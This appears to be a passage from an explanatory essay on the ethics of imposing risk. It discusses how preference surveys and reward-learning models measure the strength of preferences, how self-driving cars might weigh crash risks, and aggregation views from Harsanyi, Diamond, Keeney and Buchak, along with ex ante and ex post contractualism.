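Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of answers reveal about a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour. Preferences between lotteries determine the total score of a course of events except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures on different scales. Comparisons without lotteries or errors reveal only the order of preference, not its strength, and the team found that this is not enough to choose the best behaviour when actions have uncertain results. *Models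 of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also attributes a failure to learn the right reward to the lack of preferences over lotteries.

Karl may keep the car in its lane because he thinks two deaths are four times as bad as one, or because he thinks they are exactly twice as bad but still wants to rule out the worse crash. Thoma calls the second attitude pure risk aversion. She expects many people to share it, even after reflection, and considers it neither irrational nor immoral in a single choice, though she judges it differently when a designer settles many such choices at once.

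If utility is just the number that represents Karl's choices, lottery questions produce the same scale for him in both cases. Thoma distinguishes this formal sense of utility from a substantive sense, in which utility measures how good or bad an outcome really is. She finds that AI designers and moral philosophers widely assume the substantive sense. In that sense, a system that maximises expected utility cannot be risk-averse about value itself, though some rival theories of rational choice would allow such risk aversion.

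Economists have argued about this since expected utility theory was new. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with the older idea of utility without risk, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". If Arrow was right, a dilemma survey has only a ranking to measure.

### Can inconsistent answers show how strong a preference is?

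Researchers get more than a ranking from forced choices. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a study of traffic dilemmas, suggests that forced-choice surveys can supply initial numerical values for formal decision models, although they are not meant as a blueprint for cars. The numbers usually come from a random-utility model, which assumes that people's judgements vary a little each time they answer. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted one such model to the Moral Machine data.

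In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome has an average utility *μ*, and the utility that someone perceives on a given occasion varies around it with variance *σ*². Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this version to study language models. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)).

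The Bradley–Terry model, which is common in the training of language models, uses a slightly different curve:

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₓ − *r*ᵧ))),

where *r* is the score of an outcome. Both work backwards from the frequency of the answers. An option that wins 73 percent of the time in the Bradley–Terry model scores one point more than its rival, and one that wins 95 percent of the time scores about three points more.

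If this model described Ruth and Karl exactly, we could tell them apart, because Ruth would choose one death over two 73 percent of the time and Karl 95 percent. Ruth's answers about other numbers of deaths would show whether she was simply paying more attention than usual, which would stretch all her gaps equally. Skalse and colleagues confirm that noise of this form reveals cardinal information when the data are unlimited, but that many other kinds of noise do not. For example, if Ruth and Karl never hesitate but click the wrong button once in fifty answers, both will choose the smaller number of deaths 98 percent of the time in every question, and their mistakes will contain no information about the gaps.

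Whitfill and Slocum give an example of how the frequency of a preference can mislead about its importance. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements the same importance because people agree about them equally often. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the frequency itself is unknown and the model has to infer it from other comparisons.

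Five people also said how much they would pay to get the better chatbot response instead of the worse one, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on which response people preferred. The comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. Still, the gap should have been much smaller if choice frequencies had captured strength of preference well.

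The kidney studies are also hard to interpret when a population splits evenly between two patients. Under a random-utility model, this implies that the patients are about equally valuable, but the split may come from people who found the choice impossible and relied on one feature to decide.

A score from such a model is therefore not a rate for trading one risk against another. If killing one person scores three points better than killing two, that describes how reliably people choose the smaller number. It does not show that they would accept three times the probability of one death to avoid a risk of two. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether scores can be read this way. They acknowledge that preferences between outcomes determine only the order of utilities, so they also asked language models about lotteries. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected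 utility of its outcomes. That is some evidence that the scale also applies to choices under risk in those models, but choices between certain outcomes could not have provided it.

### Who bears the risk

Even a complete scale of value for outcomes would leave out how fairly an outcome was chosen. Suppose one of two people must suffer a harm, and it is equally bad whichever of them it is. Thoma notes that expected utility theory then appears unable to distinguish between harming one of them for certain and tossing a fair coin to decide who is harmed, although tossing the coin seems fairer.

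The same problem arises for the hundred cyclists whom the delivery vans overtake. Under setting A, each has a 1 percent chance of dying. Under setting B, the cyclist at the blind corner is certain to die. Ruth assigns both settings an expected harm of 1 and is indifferent between them. Karl assigns 1 to setting B and 1.99 to setting A, because several cyclists might die in the same year under A, so he would choose B and let the cyclist at the corner die. Someone who prefers setting A because it spreads the danger agrees with neither Ruth nor Karl, and no value for *f*(2) will represent that reason.

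Keeling has a possible answer, because he defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about what kind of action led to them. Dying after a fair lottery could then be a different outcome from dying without having had a chance, and a utility function could give the unfair death a lower value. But a respondent can say how much this difference matters only if the question mentions a lottery, and dilemmas with certain outcomes never do.

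### Can ethics leave risk to decision theory?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) describes a conventional division of labour in which moral philosophers assess actions when everything is known, and decision theorists add the probabilities and work out what is rational. Keeling relies on this division when he replies that trolley cases only help to settle the utilities in a car's expected-utility calculation.

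His reply supports a modest claim. Trolley cases can show that a property such as killing, as opposed to letting die, makes a moral difference, and that property still matters when the outcome is uncertain. This answers Nyholm and Smids if they mean that cases with certain outcomes teach us nothing about cases with uncertain ones.

But the calculation needs a cardinal utility for every outcome, and a verdict that an action is permitted or forbidden does not provide one. Keeling's case of the skidding motorcyclist may convince a programmer that killing is worse than allowing a death, but she still would not know whether to accept a 1 percent chance of killing someone to prevent a 2 percent chance of letting someone die. For that she needs to know how many times worse killing is. The standard way to find this ratio is to ask about lotteries, so ethicists cannot finish their half of the work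 without considering risk.

The other half isn't morally neutral either. Thoma calls it a mistake to assume that decision theorists can settle all questions about risk on their own. A programmer who measures utility by the number of deaths and tells the car to maximise expected utility has made two moral choices, even if she thinks of them as standard engineering. She has sided with Ruth against Karl, and she has decided that it doesn't matter how the danger is distributed.

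### What would make the inference valid?

A company that wants to derive its rule for changing lanes from dilemma answers could do so if it made the following assumptions:

- The answers express what respondents actually prefer, and not how they escape a choice they would rather refuse.
- The scale has a known shape. For example, every additional death counts the same, or people's inconsistencies follow exactly the noise model that the company has fitted.
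- The same scale applies when the outcomes are uncertain, and respondents want the car to minimise expected harm on it.
- Nothing matters about a risk except its possible outcomes and their probabilities. In particular, it does not matter who bears it or whether they agreed to.
- The company can estimate the probabilities.

The company could check the first three by asking people more questions, including some about lotteries. The fourth is a moral claim that many people reject, and the last depends on crash records and sensors.

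Some decisions about risk require only a ranking of outcomes, because either the probabilities or the victims are the same on both sides. If a pedestrian has a 0.1 percent chance of being killed with the car in one lane position and a 0.3 percent chance with it in another, Ruth and Karl both choose the first. If the car is as likely to hit a child in one position as an adult in another, a preference for sparing the child in the dilemma still applies, provided that respondents accept independence.

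Overtaking is harder, because both differ. In the fleet example, moving further out lowers the cyclist's risk from 3 to 1 in 10 million and raises the oncoming driver's from 1 to 2 in 10 million. Suppose a survey finds that people would rather save the driver if one of the two must die. The company then knows that the driver's death should weigh more than the cyclist's, but not how much more. If it simply adds up the weighted risks, its cars should move out if the driver's death weighs less than twice as much and stay in the middle of the lane if it weighs more than that. The survey result is consistent with either choice.

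## Can small risks to many people simply be added up?

Once a company knows how much each death should weigh, it can multiply every person's risk by that weight and add up the results. Whether it should do so is a separate question, which arises even if every death weighs the same. Suppose a city with a million inhabitants has to adopt one of three policies:

- Under policy A, every inhabitant bears a 3 in a million risk of death, independently of the others.
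- Under policy B, ten people whose names the city knows each bear a 20 percent risk, also independently, and everyone else is safe.
- Under policy C, one person whose name the city knows will certainly die, and everyone else is safe.

The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 0.000003 = 3 under A, 10 × 0.2 = 2 under B, and 1 under C. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths therefore ranks C first, B second and A last. A is likely to kill more people than C, since it has an 80 percent probability of killing at least two people and only a 5 percent probability of killing nobody. The ranking may still seem harsh, because C condemns one person while A exposes everybody to a risk they would hardly notice.

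### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it, his theorem has three premises:

- How good a prospect is for each individual satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory, including independence.
- How good a prospect is morally satisfies them too.
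- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is morally at least as good. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This premise is called ex ante Pareto.

If all three hold, each person has a utility scale such that the prospect with the higher sum of expected utilities is always morally better. Under a further premise, impartiality, it makes no moral difference who ends up at which level of well-being, so the city can use the same scale for everyone. Suppose surviving has a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0. Someone with a risk *p* then has an expected utility of 1 − *p*, and the city's total is its population minus the expected number of deaths. Policy C has the highest total.

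A case with two people shows why the premises lead to a sum. In one gamble, a coin toss kills both of them if it lands heads and neither if it lands tails. In another, heads kills only the first person and tails only the second. Each person has a 50 percent risk in both gambles, so by ex ante Pareto the gambles are equally good. If *f*(*n*) is the harm of *n* deaths and *f*(0) = 0, their expected harms must be equal:

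½ · *f*(2) = ½ · *f*(1) + ½ · *f*(1), so *f*(2) = 2 · *f*(1).

Ruth meets this condition and Karl does not, because she counts two deaths as twice as bad as one and he counts them as four times as bad. Karl assigns an expected harm of 2 to the first gamble and 1 to the second, so he prefers the second although it makes neither person safer. To keep his view, he has to reject ex ante Pareto.

He might reply that people care about more than their own survival. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) quotes a 1968 example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. Each member has a 25 percent risk whether they fly together or apart. If they take four separate aircraft, one of them will die and three will mourn, so Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together.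 The US president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately so that the country doesn't lose both in one crash. *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) argues more generally that a society should be able to consider whether people die alone or with others. Harsanyi's theorem can accommodate this if the utilities include grief and company, but their sum is then no longer just a count of deaths.

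The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that the numbers in Harsanyi's sum need not measure well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47, while one with ten and one with none have a total of 3.16. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but total utility is higher when it is shared equally. Giving priority to the worse off in this way is known as prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that Harsanyi needs a further premise to get from his theorem to utilitarianism, but they still consider the theorem important because it links attitudes to inequality with attitudes to risk. Someone who gives priority to the worse off in this way must also think it better for an individual to have a moderate level of well-being for certain than an even chance of twice as much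 or none. Sen's objection makes little difference to the three policies if everyone would lose the same amount by dying. It matters more when a policy trades deaths against headaches or delays.

In his second argument, Harsanyi considered what a rational and sympathetic observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the city. Her risk of death would be 3 in a million under A, 2 in a million under B and 1 in a million under C. If she cares only about surviving, she will choose C whether she is cautious or adventurous, because each policy has only two possible outcomes for her and C gives her the best chance of surviving.

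Both arguments assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If people disagree about them, or the probabilities are unknown, Harsanyi's premises can conflict with each other.

### What people pay and risk for small benefits

Governments routinely add up small risks when they decide how much to spend on safety, using the value of a statistical life. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) defines this as the payment that would compensate someone for a small change in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that change. If each of a million people would pay $9.40 to avoid a 1 in a million risk of dying, together they would pay $9.4 million to prevent one expected death, which was the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2015. Schelling helped establish this approach in a 1968 essay by asking what a small reduction in risk is worth to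 the people who benefit from it, rather than what a particular person's life is worth.

If the city applies this figure to everyone, it should be willing to pay $28.2 million to eliminate the risks of policy A, $18.8 million for policy B and $9.4 million for policy C. But people would actually pay more per unit of risk reduction when their existing risk is higher, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. In the simplest version of the model that Adler and colleagues use, money has no value to its owner after death, and the rate people will pay is inversely proportional to their probability of survival. Someone with a 20 percent risk would pay 25 percent more for a small reduction than an equally rich person who is almost sure to live. As death becomes certain, the rate grows without limit, and the person who would certainly die under policy C might pay everything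 she owns to survive.

Rich people would also pay more than poor people to reduce a risk, but agencies tend to use one figure for everybody. Adler and colleagues recall that US officials rejected a higher value for airline passengers, and that a lower value for older people in air pollution rules was badly received. What people would pay does not by itself justify a single figure, so using one reflects a decision to treat people equally. Goodall adds that paying $9.4 million does not make it legal to kill someone. The official figure shows that governments add up small risks in practice, but it was never meant to settle whether one known person should die so that a million others can avoid a tiny risk.

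In 1997, the philosopher Alastair Norcross argued from the risks people accept for convenience that enough headaches can outweigh a death. A lower national speed limit would save lives, but few people think a country must adopt one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is that many people save a little time. The same reasoning applies if a million people have a headache and each can drive to a pharmacy at a 1 in a million risk of dying on the way. If the trip is worth the risk to each of them, ex ante Pareto implies that it is better if they all go, even though the expected number of deaths is 1.

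This is a strong argument against the view that no number of small benefits can justify a death, since anyone who holds that view would have to oppose most driving. But the people in the example choose their own risk and receive the benefit themselves, and nobody knows beforehand who will die. To conclude that the city may let one known person die to cure a million headaches, we would have to assume that it makes no difference whether a million people share a risk or one person bears all of it. Someone who prefers policy A to policy C rejects that assumption.

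### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's premise that moral evaluation satisfies independence. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical people who could receive it. The government can give the good to the first person outright or toss a coin. One person goes without either way, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a fair chance.

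Expected utility theory rates the two options equally if outcomes are described only by who receives the good. The same is true when a coin decides who suffers a harm. If the city chose the victim of policy C by lot, every inhabitant would have a 1 in a million risk, and one person would still die. Diamond would prefer the lottery, while someone who counts expected deaths would be indifferent.

His example does not show how many additional deaths a city should accept to distribute a risk more fairly. Epstein and Segal developed one theory that allows for this trade-off. They kept a strong form of the Pareto condition but replaced independence with two other conditions. Under the first, if two options are equally good, swapping their probabilities in a lottery between them, for example from 30 and 70 percent to 70 and 30 percent, makes the lottery no better or worse. Under the second, if two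 options are equally good for society but some people are better off with one and some with the other, tossing a coin between them is better than choosing either. Together with a technical condition, these imply that moral value is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities and not a simple sum.

One function of this kind gives each person facing risk *p* a score of *p* + *k* · *p*², where *k* measures how much the city objects to concentrating risk on a few people. The city adds up the scores and chooses the policy with the lowest total.

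| Policy | Total score | If *k* = 0 | If *k* = 1 | If *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 0.000009*k* | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 + 0.4*k* | 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| C | 1 + *k* | 1 | 2 | 4 |

When *k* is 0, the city counts only expected deaths. Policy A becomes better than C once *k* exceeds 2, and better than B once it exceeds 2.5. At *k* = 3, the original order is completely reversed. A city with that value would accept almost four expected deaths, spread over a million people, to save one known person from certain death. Someone who finds this excessive can choose a smaller *k*, but any value above 0 means accepting some extra deaths to make the chances fairer.

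Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that giving artificial lotteries a moral role would lead to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent, although they defend the preference for lotteries. Diamond's view also seems to imply that the government should toss the coin again after it lands, because one of the two people is then certain to go without, which is the situation Diamond wanted to avoid. His defenders can answer that the loser has already had a fair chance and cannot demand another. This is plausible, but it means that the same distribution of goods can be better or worse depending on how it came about.

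The philosopher John Broome would include that history in the description of the outcome, as Keeling's broad definition of outcomes also allows. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) see some truth in this response, but they object that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether this can be done without contradiction. Even if the response works, it defends only the theory and not the practice of counting deaths, because a death toll omits whether each victim had a fair chance.

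### Keeney's price for equal risks

One way to account for fairness while still counting only deaths is to change how much each additional death matters. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours a more equal distribution of risk must be risk-seeking.

Suppose one of two people will certainly die, or each has an independent 50 percent risk. The second option is more equal, but it leads to no deaths with a probability of 25 percent, one with 50 percent and two with 25 percent. Someone who judges only by the number of deaths and still prefers it must accept that

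½ · *f*(1) + ¼ · *f*(2) < *f*(1), which means that *f*(2) < 2 · *f*(1).

Ruth is indifferent between one certain death and the independent risks, and Karl prefers the certain death. Anyone who prefers the independent risks would also prefer a 50 percent chance of two deaths to one certain death. Such a person must therefore consider the second death less bad than the first. Keeney showed that this conflicts with catastrophe aversion, which means preferring a higher probability of a few deaths to a lower probability of many when the expected number is the same.

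Suppose the city counts the first death fully and each further death as some fixed fraction of it. Policy A would be better than C only if that fraction were below about one fortieth. With such an extreme discount, the city would care a great deal about whether anybody dies but would consider ten deaths only slightly worse than one.

Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent. Gajdos and colleagues give an example in which they are not. A hurricane threatens two cities with 50 inhabitants each. Each city has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed, but at most one will be. The government can protect one city completely, leaving the other's inhabitants with a 10 percent risk, or divide its aid and reduce everyone's risk to 5 percent. Either way there is a 10 percent probability that 50 people die, so the fairer policy of dividing the aid doesn't change the distribution of death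 tolls. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich also point out that the assumption of independence limits the relevance of Keeney's result to real catastrophes, and they extend his analysis to correlated risks.

An early survey suggests that a function of the death toll alone mixes up two concerns, avoiding catastrophes and giving people equal chances. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton et al., 1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* with an independent risk of 1/*N* for each person. Most respondents showed catastrophe aversion, which favours the certain death. They could still care about equal chances, since each person's risk is 1/*N* in both cases. Keeney's function does not allow this combination, because it treats the certain death of an unidentified person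 and that of a known person as equally bad.

Later surveys mostly found the opposite attitude to large accidents. Of the 19 results Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. The questions were hypothetical, and in the best-known study the preference reversed when the researchers described lives saved instead of deaths. Respondents who gamble on a larger accident may just be avoiding a sure loss, so their answers are weak evidence that they want to distribute risk equally.

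Keeney's later paper with Winkler, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), evaluates the fairness of people's chances, the fairness of the resulting deaths and the number of deaths separately. A city that does this can favour equal chances without treating the second death as less important than the first. It still has to decide how many lives fairness is worth, as it does when it chooses *k*. In *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) found that when the only outcomes are life and death, there are more ways to respect both ex ante and ex post objectives than in Harsanyi's general setting.

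### Buchak's weighted probabilities

The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that a rational person must weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, a person starts with the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The weight ranges from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements count for less, and the person is risk-averse even if every life has the same value to her.

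Thoma describes a case where this changes the choice. An automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 at the first and 1.5 at the second. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the second option is worth only 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the centre should save the one person for certain. This is the pure risk aversion that Thoma accepts in single choices. For readers who remain unconvinced, she lowers the chance of saving the three to 34 percent. The expected number is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre would still choose the second accident.

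One reply uses Harsanyi's observer. Suppose the four people do not yet know which of them will be alone at the first accident. A policy of going to the first accident gives each of them a 25 percent chance of survival, while a policy of going to the second gives each a ¾ × ½ = 37.5 percent chance. All four would prefer the second policy, even if they weigh probabilities as Buchak allows, because *r* always gives more weight to a higher chance of survival. The centre's caution about the number of lives saved therefore makes everyone's prospects worse. This reply is less persuasive once the accidents have happened, because the person at the first accident would then lose a certain rescue and gain nothing from the second policy.

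Small risks are different. If an option leads to *D* deaths with probability *p* and otherwise to none, its risk-weighted cost is

*D* · (1 − *r*(1 − *p*)).

In the lane-change case, staying in the lane carries a 0.3 percent risk of one death and changing lanes a 0.1 percent risk of two. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the costs are

- 1 × (1 − 0.997²) ≈ 0.0060 for staying, and
- 2 × (1 − 0.999²) ≈ 0.0040 for changing lanes.

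The car should change lanes, just as it should if it minimises expected deaths, because each cost is almost exactly twice the corresponding expected number of deaths.

This is not a peculiarity of squaring. If *r* is smooth near 1 and has a positive slope *s* there, then *r*(1 − *p*) is approximately 1 − *s* · *p* when *p* is small. The cost is therefore approximately

*D* · *s* · *p*,

which is *s* times the expected number of deaths. Since *s* is the same for both options, it cannot change which of them is better, unless their expected deaths are so close that the small error in the approximation matters. A person can be very cautious in the rescue case and still rank tiny risks almost exactly as Ruth does.

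Defenders of risk aversion can avoid this result by choosing a function that is infinitely steep at 1, such as *r*(*p*) = 1 − √(1 − *p*). The badness of an option is then *D* · √*p*, which is about 0.055 for staying in the lane and 0.063 for changing lanes, so the car should stay. A smooth function can also favour staying if it is extreme enough. With *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵐ, *m* must exceed about 480, and someone with that attitude would give practically no weight to a 50 percent chance of saving any number of people. Buchak's theory therefore permits Karl's choice in the lane-change case, but ordinary caution in larger gambles does not lead to it.

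Risk aversion does not favor policy A either. A has a 95 percent chance of killing somebody, so it is a large risk for the city as a whole. The table compares the three policies under several risk-averse views. Lower numbers are better.

| How the city evaluates a policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Karl's view (expected square of the number of deaths) | 12 | 5.6 | 1 |
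| *r*(*p*) = *p*², applied to the number of deaths | 3.96 | 2.69 | 1 |
| *r*(*p*) = *p*², applied to each person's survival, then added up | 6 | 3.6 | 1 |

Each of these views ranks C first and A last, and the risk-averse ones put A even further behind than a comparison of expected deaths would. Views that are cautious about the total death toll penalize A because far more than three people could die. Caution on behalf of each individual also counts against A, because a risk-averse person gives extra weight to even a tiny loss of safety, and A reduces the safety of a million people.

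Bradley and Stefánsson found a similar difficulty for theories like Buchak's in Diamond's coin toss. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and both weigh probabilities by *r*(*p*) = *p*². A half chance of the kidney is then worth 0.25 to each of them, so the coin toss is worth 0.5 in total, while giving the kidney to one patient outright is worth 1. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that these theories can support the coin toss only with quite specific assumptions that seem ad hoc. They prefer a theory in which people can value having a chance for its own sake.

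The case for policy A over policy C therefore depends on who bears the risk, and a city can't account for this by becoming more cautious about the number of deaths. It could instead score each person's risk *p* as *p* + *k* · *p*² and add up the scores, which gives concentrated risks more weight. Other philosophers object to adding risks at all. They ask what complaint each individual could make, or whether a policy violates anyone's rights.

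## When is it permissible to impose a small risk on each of many people?

According to contractualism, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as the burden it would place on them. Since different people's complaints may not be added together, a contractualist compares the strongest individual complaint against each option and chooses the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

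Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, discusses Scanlon's example of Jones, who is trapped under live transmission wires in severe pain. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for twenty minutes, and waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for another hour. Scanlon thinks we must free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. Yet Scanlon would let a company build new towers for better reception if it takes adequate precautions, even though some of the builders will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. To explain the difference, a contractualist has to decide how strong a person's complaint is when nobody knows yet who will be hurt.

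### Complaints before and after the outcome

An ex ante contractualist weights a complaint by the probability of the harm, so a complaint against a 1 percent risk of death is a hundredth as strong as a complaint against certain death. An ex post contractualist gives full weight to the complaint of whoever will actually suffer the harm. The two views disagree about what the city should do when it has to choose between a tiny risk of death for a million people (A), a 20 percent risk for ten people (B) and certain death for one (C).

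| Policy | Largest risk to any one person | Chance that at least one person dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0003% | 95% | 3 |
| B | 20% | 89% | 2 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Ex ante, the strongest complaint is weakest under A and strongest under C, which reverses the ranking by expected deaths. The ex post ranking is less clear. If only the size of the worst harm matters, the three policies are practically tied, since somebody will probably die under each. Scanlon breaks ties between equally strong complaints by the number of people who have them, which would favour C. Rüger thinks an ex post contractualist should also consider the probability that enough people will die to outweigh the complaint on the other side. A city that considered only the probability of at least one death would choose B.

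### Frick's three vaccines

Johann Frick, a philosopher who defends the ex ante version, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already identify by their genes.

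Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to 1,000 expected deaths. An ex post contractualist would prefer vaccine 1 to either of them, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg. They would probably be indifferent between vaccines 2 and 3. Frick ranks vaccine 2 first, then vaccine 1, then vaccine 3.

Frick's main argument starts with one child, Ann. Suppose her life is worth 10 in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she dies. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and vaccine 2 is worth 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was in their best interest at the time. This leads Frick to ex ante Pareto, which is also one of Harsanyi's premises.

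The argument permits many deaths. On the same scale, a vaccine with a 19 percent risk of death would be worth 8.1 to each child, so Frick would have to prefer it to vaccine 1, although about 190,000 children would die. He could reply that the number is this high only because we assumed that a paralysed leg reduces the value of a life by a fifth. If it reduced that value by 1 percent, he would reject any vaccine with a risk of death above 1 percent. But he would still accept nearly 10,000 deaths to spare the other children a much smaller harm.

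### Does it matter whether we can identify the victims?

Rüger adds a fourth vaccine. It fails for exactly 1,000 children because of their genes, and we have tested everybody, but a computer failure has destroyed the link between results and names. As far as anyone knows, each child has the same prospects as with vaccine 2, so Frick has to permit it. If a technician restores the records, the fourth vaccine becomes as objectionable as vaccine 3, although neither the vaccine nor the group of children who will die has changed.

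In another of his examples, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You have to choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box or the heavy boxes, or he will kill everyone. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the heavy boxes, the glass will stop the bullets, but the debris will disfigure the 25 people inside and lower the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5.

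If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both versions of contractualism require you to protect her. If the boxes are opaque and the hostages don't know which kind they are in, each has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. The shot at that box gives every hostage an expected value of 9.62, and the shots at the other boxes give 9.52, so an ex ante contractualist has to let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box.

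The numbers matter here in a way that contractualists usually reject. The options would be equally good with 20 heavy boxes, the point at which 0.5 units for each disfigured person add up to the 10 units for one death. With fewer than 20, the answer would reverse. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", because a larger group improves each hostage's own odds. Rüger replies that nobody's injury becomes worse when more people are injured in the same way.

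Frick's reply has some force, since all 26 hostages would ask for the shot at the ordinary box. But his view also gives decision-makers a reason not to find out who is at risk. Frick permits ignorance only when it results from "justifiable limits" on what we can spend on further information, so an ex ante contractualist must also accept a duty to investigate. This duty matters for a company that could easily predict from its own data which users a product will harm.

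Frick thinks that caring more about identified victims is more than a bias. In one of his cases, we can either rescue Jones, a miner who will otherwise die, or spend the money on making the mine safer, which would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners. The safety work would save two lives in expectation. But Frick would rescue Jones, who has the strongest complaint because each of the others would have their risk reduced by only two percentage points.

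If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 expected lives, but Jones would still have the largest individual complaint. Frick concedes that his theory goes too far in this case and that other moral principles, such as concern for the total loss of life, must sometimes override it. Rüger finds this ad hoc and points out that an ex post contractualist could use the same principles. These principles would not help with the opaque boxes either, since adding up also favours the shot that kills. Rüger also doubts that an ex post contractualist must abandon Jones in the original case, because the safety work has only about a 60 percent chance of saving at least two people.

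Another example, from Sophia Reibetanz, is less favourable to Frick. A man can disarm a mine in a field, but will certainly get pneumonia if he does. If he doesn't, the mine will injure one of the hundred people who work there, and the injury will be ten times as bad as pneumonia. Since nobody knows who will be injured, Frick's view implies that each worker's complaint is only a tenth as strong as the man's, so he may leave the mine where it is. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) finds that ex ante contractualism fits many intuitions about preventive medicine and identifies important considerations, even if it cannot be a complete ethics of risk.

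There may be other reasons to favour people we can identify. Fried quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that great efforts to rescue trapped miners express solidarity with everyone in the community. She suspects that we favour identifiable people mainly because it is horrifying to watch someone die whom we could save. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that societies spend far more to save a known person than to prevent a death among strangers, although the suffering seems to be the same.

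Sometimes we can't identify the victims even afterwards. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so we know who the five victims are. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, so we can tell that it does harm but not which patients it harmed. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, a rise we can't distinguish from chance. Its victims have as much reason to object as those of the first chemical. A theory that gave weight only to complaints from people we can identify would favour companies whose products cause common diseases.

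### Deciding as if we knew the outcome

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against the premise that we should do what is in everyone's interest ex ante. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second gives one child perfect sight (utility 1) and leaves the other severely impaired (utility 0.65). Each child is equally likely to be the one who gets perfect sight.

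The second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so ex ante Pareto favours it. But Teresa thinks that helping the worse-off child matters more than a slightly higher total. She would choose the first medicine for Bill's sake if she knew that Adam would be the lucky one, and for Adam's sake if she knew that Bill would be. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose the first medicine now, since she would choose it whatever she learned.

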